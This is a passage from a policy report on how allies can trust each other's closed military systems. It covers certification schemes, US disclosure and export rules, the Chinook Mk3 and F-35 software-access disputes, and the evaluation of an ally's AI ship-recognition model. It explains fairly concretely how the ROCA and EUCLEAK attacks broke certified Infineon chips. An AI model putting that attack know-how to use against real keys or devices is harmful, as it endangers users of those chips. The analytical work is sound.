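A smaller group of European governments went further in SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), which had eight participants, including Britain and Norway. It covered EAL 1 to EAL 4 for all products, and higher levels in agreed technical fields, such as smart cards. Certification bodies had to prove extra competence in those fields. The governments excluded purely commercial certification bodies because they thought recognition depended on mutual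 trust between government organizations. They kept the exception for classified information.

The EU has replaced the national schemes behind this agreement with a single one, the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC). It has applied since 27 February 2025, and ENISA announced the first certificates, from France, that April. The national schemes could finish evaluations already under way, but atsec reports that they could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026.

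| Arrangement | What it recognises | Who may certify | Legal force | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, 2000 | EAL 1–4 | Public or private bodies | None | A state may refuse |
| Common Criteria, 2014 | EAL 1–2, or parts of EAL 3–4 under a collaborative profile | Public or private bodies | None | A state may refuse |
| SOG-IS, 2010 | EAL 1–4, and higher for smart cards and some other hardware | One government-backed body per country | Agreement between agencies | A state may refuse |
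| EUCC, from 2025 | "Substantial" (AVA_VAN 1–2) and "high" (AVA_VAN 3–5) | Public or private bodies, with state authorisation for "high" | Binding EU law | Left to member states |

EUCC reverses the policy on commercial bodies by allowing them to issue certificates, including at level "high". TrustCB, which certified the NXP chip at that level, is a private company. In return, the rules require more supervision. National authorities must re-examine a sample of at least 4 percent of certificates each year. Every body that issues "high" certificates must be peer-assessed at least every five years. The assessors normally visit in person and may interview the laboratory's evaluators. ENISA publishes the results of these peer assessments, including unfavourable ones, after removing sensitive information.

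Recognition outside the EU is less settled. Comments by Eurosmart (2023), a digital security trade association, show that a draft of the rules said member states should leave the worldwide arrangement in the areas EUCC covers, but the two systems now coexist. ENISA explains that countries outside the EU accept EUCC certificates from public bodies that already took part in the worldwide arrangement, and accept those from private bodies only if a national authority has overseen the individual certificate. ENISA calls this a short-term solution. In August 2025, the EU and the United States committed to negotiating mutual recognition in cybersecurity. In June 2026, DIGITALEUROPE was still urging them, in the industry paper *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), to begin with a deal limited to product testing. EUCC's legal basis may also change, since the European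 Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the Cybersecurity Act.

### Two flaws that evaluators missed

Researchers found two serious flaws, ROCA and EUCLEAK, in secure chips made by the German company Infineon. European countries recognise one another's certificates for secure chips up to the highest assurance levels, and laboratories have more experience attacking these chips than any other kind of product.

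ROCA affected keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can work out the primes from N can break the key. Small chips take a long time to find large primes, so Infineon's software used a shortcut. It built each prime p in the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of many small primes, and only k and a are random. This form guarantees that none of those small primes divides p, which saves the chip many failed attempts. But in a 2,048-bit key, whose primes are 1,024 bits long, k and a together supply only about 300 random bits. That is still far too many to guess. The weakness is that an attacker who knows the form can use a technique invented by the mathematician Don Coppersmith to reconstruct a whole prime from partial knowledge of it.

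Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take one processor core less than 100 years. A thousand rented cores could therefore do it in about five weeks. The researchers had neither Infineon's source code nor the laboratory's report. They studied large numbers of keys the chips had produced and noticed they were less random than they should have been. The pattern shows in the public key alone, so anyone who knows it can check a key in a fraction of a second.

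The Infineon chips had been generating weak keys since at least 2012. Infineon said that Germany's BSI had certified the software function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The consequences were greatest in Estonia, where about 750,000 national identity cards contained the chips. Researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but the Estonian authorities learned of it only at the end of August. In November they suspended the electronic functions of cards that had not received a fix.

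EUCLEAK lasted longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found that Infineon's software leaked secrets while it made digital signatures with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r × d) mod n

where d is the secret key and h is derived from the message. The signature itself consists of r and s, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get d. The time that Infineon's software took to compute k⁻¹ depended on the number it was inverting, and a probe held close to the chip could pick up the differences in its electromagnetic emissions. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in securely. An attacker would need to have the device in hand and open it, but a few minutes of measurements are enough.

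Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels that missed the flaw over 14 years. Those evaluations were probably far from independent, because when a manufacturer builds a card on a certified chip, the laboratory evaluating the card can rely on the results of the chip's evaluation. An early mistake can therefore pass into many later certificates. Even so, the laboratories were supposed to test for this kind of leak.

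ROCA and EUCLEAK show that evaluators can miss a flaw even when they have access to secret evidence. Two failures among thousands of certificates don't show that most evaluations are bad, and EUCLEAK is hard to exploit. Outsiders found ROCA by studying the product's output in bulk, and Roche worked out how the signing software behaved by studying a similar chip on a card that he could program himself. A relying nation that can run a closed AI model on its own inputs should therefore do so, even if it also has a good certificate from the producing nation.

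EUCC now has rules for handling newly discovered flaws, though the manufacturer first assesses how serious they are. The certification body can suspend the certificate, normally for up to 42 days. The manufacturer must then notify buyers, but may leave out any reasons for the suspension that would create a security risk if disclosed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a change that fixes an exploitable flaw counts as major and requires re-evaluation, so buyers who insist on certified versions may have to wait for the fix.

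### What a protection profile for an AI model would need

A protection profile could be useful to allies because it describes what a product must do without revealing how any particular product does it. Nation B could help write the profile for ship-recognition models, and so influence the tests, without seeing Nation A's model.

By the end of 2025, neither the EU's list of recommended profiles nor the announcements on the Common Criteria portal included a profile for AI models, although a national scheme or a company may have drafted one. The EU's list covers hardware such as passports, payment terminals, vehicle tachographs and secure chips. The closest precedent on the portal is the profile for biometrics, because a fingerprint reader, like an AI model, estimates how well an input matches what it has learned and is sometimes wrong. The group that developed that profile also drafted "toolboxes"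 of attacks that use imitation fingerprints, faces, eyes and veins.

The profile would first have to define the product, which should include the weights, the threshold for "hostile" and the software that prepares the sensor data. The profile would also have to specify the operating conditions, such as the types of sensor, the sea states and the proportion of harmless ships. Otherwise A could choose easy conditions, much as the Windows profile assumed friendly users.

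The claims would have to be statistical. Suppose the profile allowed at most one false alarm per thousand harmless ships. A model with exactly that error rate would have a 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent, chance of getting through 3,000 harmless ships without a false alarm. An evaluator who wanted 95 percent confidence would therefore need to test about 3,000 harmless ships without a false alarm, or more if any occurred. The ships would have to be different, because 3,000 pictures of the same forty tankers would not be independent tests. The test images would also have to stay secret from A's engineers, who could otherwise train the model on them. The profile could describe how to choose the images without including them.

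Evaluators would also need an agreed scale for rating attacks. For smart cards, they rate an attack by factors such as the time, skill and equipment it takes, and the EU updates its guidance as attackers improve. A scale for AI might include how many inputs an attacker can try, and whether they have a copy of the weights or have tampered with the training data. The existing assurance levels would suit AI poorly, because the higher ones depend on reading the design and the code, which reveal little about why a neural network misclassifies a tanker as a frigate.

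Retraining would be the hardest part to write rules for. Under the EU's December 2025 rules, any change that may weaken the certified assurance is major, and many minor changes can add up to a major one. Retraining can alter every weight in a model, so each new version would presumably need a full evaluation. The profile could allow a shorter test for small updates, but it would have to specify how much a model may change before its old results no longer count.

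## Disclosure rules: what may be told to which ally

Even if allies agreed on how to test ship-recognition models, nation B could read the results of nation A's tests only if A's rules allowed it. Information is releasable to a foreign government if officials may lawfully pass it to that government. They decide this item by item and country by country, so one ally may receive a report that another doesn't know exists. The United States is the best example because it supplies many of its allies' weapons and has published much of its procedure, though not the underlying policy.

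### Who decides in Washington

The National Disclosure Policy governs which classified military information the US government may give to other governments. The policy and its annex are both classified. The annex sets the highest classification level that each country may receive in each category of information. *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024) outlines the policy. It is a textbook from DSCU, the Pentagon's school for officials who handle arms sales and military aid.

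A committee runs the policy. Its permanent members represent the State Department, the Pentagon, the three military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Others, such as the Director of National Intelligence, vote when a case directly concerns them. Disclosure officers in the service or agency that produced the information make most decisions, within the annex's limits.

The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) lists eight categories of classified military information: military organization and training, equipment in service, research and development, production, combined operations, the deployment of US forces, North American defence, and military intelligence. The directive's current version is not public.

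Nation A's ship-recognition model would fall into several of these categories. Its operating manual concerns equipment in service, but the labelled pictures of foreign warships are military intelligence. Source code has usually counted as production information, and the weights might too, since anyone who has them can reproduce the model. B could therefore be eligible to receive A's secret operating manual but not any secret information about how A built the model.

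An officer who wants to release something within these limits must also find that it meets five criteria:

- The release fits US foreign policy towards the recipient.
- A leak would not put US military technology or operations at unreasonable risk.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The benefit to the United States is at least equal to the information's value.
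- The release contains only what its purpose requires.

American teams check the third criterion by visiting other countries and inspecting how they vet staff and store secrets. The United States has general security agreements with about 72 countries, which also let those countries' governments inspect American arrangements.

The last criterion could cause the most trouble for an ally seeking assurance. If the purpose is a sale, the directive requires officials to make clear that they won't divulge research and development data. Equipment remains in development until it has passed its suitability tests, so the results of those tests probably count as development data, which a buyer doesn't get. B would have to persuade A that judging the model is a legitimate purpose separate from operating it.

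If a release would exceed the annex's limit or fail a criterion, officials must refuse it or seek an exception. B can't apply for an exception itself, so a committee member has to sponsor the request. For a weapon, the sponsor is normally the service that developed it. The 1992 directive required the sponsor to analyse the damage a leak would do, how easily the recipient could reverse-engineer the item, and whether similar technology was available elsewhere. It gave the committee ten working days to deliberate. The disclosure policy is one of thirteen review channels that DSCU counts in the Pentagon, though a single case is unlikely to need them all.

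### The rule against false impressions

American officials must not give a foreign government the false impression that the United States is ready to release classified equipment or information. Much military hardware is unclassified, but a buyer may need classified information to operate or repair it. Officials must therefore get authority to disclose the most secret information that a deal would eventually require before they discuss any of it. Until then they may not even quote a price, according to *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, part of the manual of DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to foreign governments.

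This rule keeps allies from buying something and then discovering that they can't get the information they need to use it. But it also makes it harder for them to find out what evidence exists. The 1992 directive told officials to remove references to unreleasable documents, where practical, from the papers they released, and to discourage the release of bibliographies. If a British officer had received an American paper on Patriot before the Iraq war, an official following these instructions could have first deleted any mention of the tests in which the system misclassified its targets, so the officer would not have known to ask for them.

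### Release markings and third countries

A classified American document shows its level of secrecy and often who may read it. "NOFORN" means no foreign national may see it, while "REL TO USA, GBR" means the originator, the organization that produced the information, has approved its release to Britain. DSCA's manual requires written consent from the official responsible for classifying the information before disclosure, unless the originator has already marked it for release to the intended recipient. A test team can therefore avoid months of argument later by writing a releasable summary at the same time as the full report.

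A country that receives information may not pass it on without the consent of the country that supplied it. US law requires foreign buyers to agree not to transfer American equipment or technical data to anyone else, or use it for a new purpose, without American consent. US officials likewise need an ally's written consent to pass on that ally's secrets, and they need every party's agreement to release information that several countries produced together.

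NATO has a similar rule, known as originator control. Under a 1997 agreement, members may not disclose classified NATO information to a country outside the alliance without the consent of the originator, which may be NATO itself or the member that supplied the information.

Suppose A has told B in confidence that its model often mistakes tankers for frigates in heavy rain. B's captain can stop relying on the model's labels in those conditions but, under originator control, can't explain why to a ship from nation C sailing alongside.

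The rule could also restrict A. If A trained its model on pictures from several allies, any of them might argue that the weights contain its information and that A needs its consent to share them. The 1992 directive does not settle whether a model's weights count as information from the pictures it was trained on.

### Export controls and the AUKUS exemption

Export controls are a separate obstacle. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and of technical data about them, which include classified information relating to a weapon and the information needed to test it. Officials or engineers can export technical data just by talking to a foreign visitor, and DSCU warns that inviting allies to watch a demonstration of an American weapon inside the United States may also count as an export. In a sale between governments, the signed agreement authorizes the US government's own exports,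 but companies need separate permission.

Australia, Britain and the United States have loosened these controls among themselves under their AUKUS defence partnership. An exemption from American licensing began on 1 September 2024, and the final rule (Federal Register, 2025) took effect on 30 December 2025. Exporters need no licence for transfers within the three countries' territory if everyone involved is a registered American company, a national government department or an approved "Authorized User". More than 700 British and Australian organizations have that status. The exemption covers classified items, and a new provision covers some transfers that support the three countries' forces overseas.

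The AUKUS exemption lifts only the licence requirement. Companies must still follow the rules on handling secrets, and a disclosure officer would still have to approve the release of a classified test report to Britain. Britain would also need American authorization to pass the report to Canada or Japan. One commenter asked the State Department for a general licence covering transfers to NATO members and other close allies, but the department refused because Congress had intended to ease trade only among the three AUKUS countries.

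*Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the technology that the exemption doesn't cover. In December 2025, no entry named AI, but a ship-recognition model could still fall under a broader entry. The list excludes classified electronic equipment for intelligence work. It also excludes military items that fit nowhere else in the US munitions list, unless the State Department has specifically declared them eligible.

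The exclusions can affect evaluators as well as manufacturers. One commenter asked about an American company that advises Australia's defence department on intelligence equipment, using only Australian information. The State Department replied that if the advice is classified and directly related to classified equipment on the list, the company needs a licence even though it transfers no American data or hardware. An American laboratory that Australia hired to test an Australian model might face the same requirement.

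DSCA's manual has special release procedures for electronic warfare, friend-or-foe identification, networked weapons and depleted-uranium rounds, but none for AI models. An official following the manual would have to apply the general rules and look for the closest precedent.

### Why a test report can be more secret than a verdict

Suppose A's full test report shows that the model recognises large warships reliably but misses half of all small missile boats in rough seas. An enemy who obtained the report would know to attack with small boats in bad weather. The verdict "approved" would not reveal this weakness. Even a stolen copy of the model would be less convenient than the report, because the enemy would have to run many tests to find it. The report could also reveal the limits of A's cameras and radars, which A may use in a dozen other systems.

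The 1992 directive requires particular caution with this kind of evidence. Officials must withhold specific information about a system's vulnerability to countermeasures until a sale, lease, loan or grant is complete. This stops governments from posing as customers to learn the weaknesses of American systems, but a real customer has to commit itself before learning how an enemy could defeat the product. B may be worse off than a customer. If it only sees A's labels on a shared map and never acquires the model, there is no transaction after which A would disclose the model's weaknesses.

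Export law can restrict sharing even a verdict on a system. DSCU counts certifying a weapon system as ready for use, or an aircraft as airworthy, among the controlled services.

### Five rungs of disclosure

If A is the United States, it could give B progressively more access to the ship-recognition model. The approvals below follow from the published American rules, since there is no public decision on such a model.

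| Rung | What B learns | What could leak | Likely approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A's evaluator was satisfied | Little beyond the model's existence | A disclosure officer |
| Summary with stated limits | When to distrust the labels | Conditions that an enemy could exploit | A disclosure officer, with the originator's consent |
| Full test report | Error rates by ship, sensor and weather | Sensor limits, and which ships A has watched | Every organization whose secrets it contains, and possibly an exception |
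| Supervised query access | How the model handles B's own images | Weak spots, and answers that could train an imitation | Release of the model for foreign testing, and approval of each visit |
| Weights | Whatever B can discover through unlimited testing | The entire capability, permanently | Senior disclosure approval, export authorization and probably an exception |

With only a verdict, B is in the same position as the allies who received NATO's memorandum on the KG-84. A slightly longer summary could be far more useful. It might state that A tested the model on 4,000 ships in daylight, that the model wrongly marked two harmless ships in a thousand as hostile, and that nobody had tested it at night. B's captain could act on that immediately. An enemy would also like to know that the night tests were missing, but would not learn whether the model fails in the dark.

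The full report would let B's experts check whether the summary was fair. It would probably be the hardest document to clear, because it might combine material from the model's developers, the office that runs the sensors, the intelligence agency that supplied the pictures and perhaps another ally. Any of them could refuse to let their material be shared. A might get most of the benefit by releasing an edited version, but B would then have to trust A's choice of what to remove.

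Under supervised query access, B's experts bring their own images to A's laboratory and see how the model labels them, without holding a copy of the model. B would learn how the model performs in its own waters, which A's report may not cover. The 1992 directive allows foreign tests of classified American equipment, normally at an American site or under strict American control, if the United States has already approved the item for disclosure. Approving a classified visit counts as a disclosure decision. Posting a liaison officer to the laboratory would not avoid these limits either, since the Department of Defense (2005) barred making exceptions to the disclosure policy to accommodate foreign liaison officers.

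The number of queries would be contentious. If B needed to submit some 3,000 images of harmless ships to check the false-alarm rate, A could not limit it to a few dozen queries. But the system's labels for 3,000 images would also help B, or a spy in its team, train an imitation of the system. A could reduce this risk by showing only the labels, not the model's numerical scores. B's choice of images would also show A which ships B had been watching, so B would need permission under its own disclosure rules to submit them.

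Query access might be easier to approve than the full report, even though it is a higher rung. B would see the model's mistakes on B's pictures, but not A's intelligence or the raw output of A's sensors.

The closest precedent for handing over weights is the library in a radar warning receiver, a device that tells a pilot which radars are tracking the aircraft. The library describes the signals of known radars and draws on secret intelligence. The United States can give a buyer a version of the underlying database so the buyer can program the receiver itself, or send the data to an American facility that builds the library. Bodies including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency must approve either arrangement in principle before the United States offers its support, and must give specific approval later. A buyer can also use its own data. Nation A could similarly retrain its model for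 B's waters in an American facility and deliver it inside a tamper-resistant device. B would have a working copy but could not examine the weights. It could try to negotiate more access in the purchase contract.

In war, A might have to disclose information faster. The 1992 directive allowed American commanders in actual or imminent hostilities to disclose information up to Top Secret to an ally fighting alongside them if their combined operations required it. They reported the disclosure afterwards. B's captain might therefore learn about the model's weaknesses just before a battle, with enough time to distrust some labels but too little to test the others.

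### The dispute over tight release

Governments have good reasons to be strict about disclosure. They can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, and every ally given a copy adds people and networks from which a spy could take it. Strict rules can also protect the relying nation, because if a list of the model's weaknesses leaked from C, an enemy could use it against B's ships as well as A's.

Critics usually complain that strict disclosure rules prevent allied forces from working together. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, warns that coalitions could field AI systems that partners cannot use because the systems rest on different doctrinal, legal and policy assumptions. Partners can't find these differences in advance unless someone tells them those assumptions. Under US rules, however, interoperability doesn't always justify disclosure. Under DSCA's manual, a wish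 to work with US forces is not enough reason to release encryption equipment to most countries outside NATO. Normally, either a US command must need secure communications with the country or US foreign policy must require the release.

Delay is another common complaint, and the public evidence is mixed. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International security* warns companies that foreign disclosure reviews may take several months. The State Department reports much faster licensing for Britain and Australia. In a three-month sample, about 18 percent of licence requests for the two countries involved technology excluded from the AUKUS exemption. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. Two commenters called the list of exclusions burdensome, but neither gave an example.

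These figures suggest that licensing is no longer the main delay for America's closest partners, but they don't cover the time officials spend on disclosure decisions. They also count a request for a minor part the same as one for a secret sensor, even though allies most need assurance about the systems that are hardest to release.

If A retrained its model every month and each review took several months, B would always be reading about an old version. Under the existing rules, a senior disclosure official can partly fix this by issuing a standing letter that specifies what subordinates may release, to whom and in what form. For the ship-recognition model, the letter could authorize the release of a verdict and a summary of the model's limits for every new version, while leaving the sensor data and weights to separate decisions. B would still have to trust A's summary, but would get it before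 the new version's labels appeared on B's map.

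## The Chinook Mk3 and the F-35: aircraft bought without full access to their software

Obstacles other than secrecy laws can also keep a relying nation from the evidence it needs. In the 1990s Britain ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from the American company Boeing. After they were delivered, Britain could not use them because it had no right to examine the software behind their cockpit displays. Britain later asked for access to the F-35 fighter's software before committing to buy the aircraft, and eventually accepted less than it had asked for.

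### Eight helicopters in storage

The Chinook is a large transport helicopter with two rotors. In July 1995 the Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the fourteen it was buying should be an enhanced version, the Mk3, with longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, traces the Mk3's problems to its cockpit. The displays for the weather radar and other new systems would not fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the Mk3 budget would not cover one, so the ministry chose a hybrid of analogue instruments and digital displays.

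British standards required evidence that the software driving the flight instruments was sound. Engineers get this evidence by analysing the source code, which is the program as its programmers wrote it, along with the documents that describe it. The contract didn't require this analysis. Officials had expected to argue that the case for the Dutch cockpit would also cover the British one, because the Mk3's displays were based on the Dutch ones. The argument failed because no other aircraft had the Mk3's hybrid cockpit.

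Boeing had delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met or exceeded the contract. The RAF could fly them only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could navigate by sight without relying on the flight displays. The audit report gives 500 feet as the minimum height, though some press accounts call it the maximum. The ministry had bought the helicopters for special forces, who needed to fly in very poor light, but under these limits they were usable only for a few trials.

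Britain lacked evidence that the Chinook Mk3's software was safe, though nobody had shown that it was faulty. Army Technology reports that Boeing refused to provide the code after officials had failed to ask for it in the order. By 2004, according to the National Audit Office, one of the main avionics contractors was willing to give access to some of its software data. However, the analysis would have been slow and expensive, and it might have proved nothing, because the old software did not suit the techniques engineers use to check a design's robustness.

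Britain could not read the code because it was a company's property and the ministry had not bought the right to read it. A favourable disclosure decision in Washington would not have given the ministry that right, so classification was not the obstacle. The contract also left out much more than software access, delivering only 55 of the 100 "essential elements" the ministry had listed for the helicopter. For most of the others, officials could find no record of why nobody had ordered them.

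### What the missing evidence cost

In 2004 the ministry began a project called Fix to Field to make the Mk3s fit for special operations. By early 2007 it had spent £17 million on preparations, and the first usable helicopter was still at least four years away. British troop numbers in Afghanistan were rising, so in March 2007 the ministry cancelled the project and replaced it with one called Reversion, which would convert the helicopters to roughly the standard of its ordinary Chinooks. The National Audit Office's *Performance of the Ministry of Defence 2007-08* (2013) gives the costs.

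| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Original purchase | £259 million |
| Night-flying equipment | £32 million |
| Preparing Fix to Field | £17 million |
| Reversion, as then estimated | £113 million |
| Total | £421 million |

That report implies that the night-flying equipment went into the Mk3s, but the summary of the National Audit Office's separate Chinook investigation explains that the ministry fitted it to older Chinooks as a stopgap. Members of Parliament later put the cost at more than £422 million, or £52.5 million per helicopter. Without the night equipment, the cost is about £49 million each, still about 50% more than the original price.

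Reversion removed the cockpit for which Britain had no evidence and turned helicopters bought for special forces into standard ones. The RAF had good reason to trust the standard design, because the six standard Chinooks from the same order had flown satisfactorily since delivery. Boeing led the conversion under a $115 million contract, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MoD response to PAC report on Chinook MK3 helicopters* (2009), and the first converted helicopter flew in July 2009.

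Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, called the decision to buy without the source code "appalling" in UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). Refusing the unproven cockpit also created risks. The committee found that troops in Afghanistan had made more dangerous journeys by road because they had fewer helicopters. The stopgap night equipment made the older Chinooks harder to fly, and the military command that operated them rated it a key safety risk. A relying nation that rejects an ally's system for lack of evidence therefore has to consider what its forces will use instead. If nation B's captain ignores nation A's ship labels, the crew must still identify the ships another way, perhaps by sailing close enough to look.

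### Britain's new rule, and its new Chinooks

The government replied to the committee in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth*. The ministry promised not to sign a contract until it had either arranged access to essential source code or found another suitable way to show that the software was safe. Officials would count a refusal of access against the bidder. But the ministry would also consider the limits that foreign export controls might impose, so the promise is weakest where an ally's government, as well as its industry, wants to keep the code private.

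The committee had also asked the ministry to give weight to other countries' safety records. The ministry said it had already changed its approvals process to do so, provided that the foreign authority had certified the systems and could show that it was competent. A British safety case must still account for differences in where and how Britain will use the aircraft. The Mk3 would have failed even this more flexible test because nobody had certified the hybrid cockpit.

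Britain is now buying another version of the Chinook, and this time it planned for certification early. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) told Parliament that Boeing would complete the baseline certificate of design, after which British airworthiness rules would apply. Britain has closed the gap in its contracts, but a government review still listed certification as a risk to the programme. In October 2025 a minister said the schedule depended on the US government releasing information in time (UK Ministry of Defence, *Chinook Helicopters*, 2025). He reported significant progress and expected flight trials in 2027.

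### The demand for operational sovereignty

The American company Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter. In early 2006, eight partner nations were negotiating an agreement with the United States on its production, maintenance and later development. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reports that British and Australian officials told Congress they would not sign without guaranteed access to the technology they needed to operate and sustain the aircraft. *Britain Warns US Over Jet Software Codes* (Webster, 2006) reports that the British procurement minister, Lord Drayson, also feared that the Americans could "switch off" the jets without warning if Britain did not control the software.

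Britain was in a much stronger position than with the Chinook, because it had not yet committed to buying the F-35 and could threaten to cancel a £12 billion order. In May, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced a settlement under which Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it (White House, 2006). FlightGlobal reports that Britain had particularly wanted to be able to make urgent upgrades based on its own experience.

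The House of Commons Defence Committee urged the government not to sign unless the United States agreed by the end of the year to disclose everything Britain needed to operate the aircraft independently, according to DefenceTalk's *US reluctance to share technical knowledge threatens Joint Strike Fighter program*. Britain signed on 12 December. In DefenceTalk's *UK signs memo with US on Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), the ministry said it had received the assurances it needed to operate the aircraft safely and to maintain, repair and upgrade it.

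Neither the May statement nor the ministry's list of assurances mentions a right to inspect the software. A country can operate and even upgrade an aircraft without reading its code if the manufacturer supplies suitable tools and makes enough of the system adjustable. In late 2009 American officials said that no partner would receive the source code. The Defence Committee noted in 2010 that technology transfer was still causing problems, but Britain stayed in the programme.

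### Mission data in place of source code

The United States kept the F-35's code and gave its partners a say in some of the data the code uses. The aircraft's mission data files, like the library in a radar warning receiver, describe the radars and other transmitters it may encounter, so that its software can identify the signals it detects. The files also affect how the sensors search and how the software combines their results. If an entry is wrong or missing, the aircraft may mislabel a dangerous radar or fail to recognise a friendly one.

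Engineers at specialist laboratories prepare the files by converting intelligence about the transmitters in a region into a form the aircraft can read. They load the files onto F-35 computers in the laboratory, play simulated radar signals to them, and check whether the software identifies each signal correctly. After fixing any errors, they send the files to the squadrons, which load them onto their aircraft. Recordings from flights can then reveal signals that the files don't cover.

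Britain and Australia share one of these laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy share another there. Partners can therefore use their own intelligence and set their own threat priorities, without waiting for American engineers to reach their region. They also have a form of supervised query access, because they can test for themselves how the software responds to a given signal and repeat the test when the software changes.

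The arrangement has two weaknesses. If the software misreads a correct file, the partners' engineers can describe the fault but need the Americans to find and fix its cause. The laboratories are also on an American base in Florida, so the partners' control over their own data depends on continued access to the base.

### The "kill switch" rumour

Drayson's fear returned in early 2025, when relations between the United States and its allies were poor. Canada's prime minister said he was reviewing his country's F-35 order, and Portugal's defence minister had voiced similar doubts. A rumour spread that the United States could disable the jets remotely with a "kill switch", though Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* points out that neither politician mentioned one. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* calls the rumour unsubstantiated and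 says it seems to have started on social media.

On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch," and added that established agreements gave every operator what it needed to sustain and operate its aircraft effectively. Breaking Defense (2025) interpreted the statement as an attempt to reassure partners. The denial may well be true, and no public evidence contradicts it, but it comes from the producing nation, and partners without the source code can't confirm it.

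A partner could disconnect an F-35 from every outside network and check that it still flies. That would rule out a design that needs regular permission from the United States, but not a hidden command that nobody has yet sent. Reading the source code would be a better check, though the partner would also have to confirm that its aircraft run software built from that code.

Partners can learn much more about their ordinary dependence on the United States, which is a more likely source of pressure. They can count their spare parts, list the repairs that only American companies can do, and work out how soon their mission data would go out of date. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the official denial leaves out this dependence, including a supply chain centred on the United States and technical data that companies own. When TWZ asked the programme office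 about American powers to disconnect a country from parts of the programme, the office answered with general assurances about partnership. The United States needed no secret switch to remove Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system.

F-35 partners depend on software updates, whose progress they can follow in public. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found in the 2025 fiscal year that the latest software for the newest F-35 hardware was unsuitable for dedicated operational testing. For most of the year, instability and newly discovered faults also made the latest version for older aircraft largely unusable in tests. As a result, the programme fielded no new combat capability that year. The United States publishes these findings, so any ally can read them without a disclosure request. They give partners good reason to doubt optimistic promises about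 the next update, though they can't prove that there is no kill switch.

### Accepting another nation's airworthiness certificate

A country that can't examine an aircraft's software may still need to certify that the aircraft is safe to fly. Military authorities increasingly do this by recognising one another's work, much as governments recognise Common Criteria certificates. In Europe they follow the European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025), which contains more than 90 pages of questions and goals for assessing a foreign authority, including its inspections, its oversight of production and its certification of aircraft. According to *A common language for military airworthiness*, a guide by the consultancy Baines Simmons, a satisfied authority can then accept the other's oversight without repeating it, although each nation still issues its own approvals.

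Recognition is limited in scope and time. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognised Military Regulators* shows that Britain recognises the US Air Force's airworthiness authority in all four of those areas until February 2030. The Dutch Ministry of Defence (2024) lists its recognition of the same authority as ending in September 2027. An agreement may also cover only certain aircraft and documents. For the F-35, the Italian Ministry of Defence's (2026) table includes an "as built" statement of compliance, which covers the aircraft the factory produced as well as the approved design. This helps a relying nation because a design certificate can't show that the factory followed the design.

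Norway recognises F-35 approvals even from a country that did not design the aircraft. The Norwegian Military Airworthiness Authority (2025) lists Australian type certificates, which approve an aircraft's design, among the documents it accepts for the F-35A. The Australian certificate presumably rests on American evidence, so Norway may be relying on Australia's judgement of whatever the United States chose to share. This saves Norway a great deal of work, but if the Americans missed a fault, Australia could pass the mistake on to Norway, as can happen with smart card certificates.

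Norway recognises fewer kinds of approval from some other partners. By May 2026 it recognised Danish organisations that maintain the F-35A, train its technicians or manage its continuing airworthiness, but the Norwegian Military Airworthiness Authority (2026) does not list Danish approvals for design and production. For Finland, it lists design and production approvals too. A country can therefore rely on an ally's maintenance approvals without relying on its design approvals.

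Airworthiness authorities assess whether an aircraft is safe to fly and maintain. An aircraft can meet their requirements and still misidentify a friendly ship as an enemy, so a partner can learn little about the aircraft's mission data from a recognised certificate. The certificate is also weak evidence that the aircraft has no kill switch, unless the issuing authority looked for one.

### Which remedy suits an AI model

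After the Chinook, Britain's rule was to demand evidence that met its own standards. This gives the buyer the most independence, but the buyer must demand the evidence before signing the contract and needs experts who can use it. F-35 partners rely on American engineering and on certificates from other authorities, while keeping control of some of their own data. This is quicker and more realistic for a small country, but faults in the withheld software can affect every partner at once.

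Demanding the source code of nation A's ship-recognition model would not help B much, because source code reveals so little about a neural network's mistakes. The second half of the British rule, which allows another way to show that software is safe, would be more useful. B could ask for supervised query access to each new version and for notice of any change to the weights or thresholds. It should get these rights into the contract, because A's contractor might own the model and could refuse access even if A's government had no objection.

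B could also ask for something like mission data. A might design the system to check each label against a file of known vessels, which B would maintain for its own waters. If the model marked a local ferry as hostile, the system could use the file to correct the label before it appeared on the captain's map. B could maintain the file without seeing the model's weights or showing A how it had tracked the ferry.

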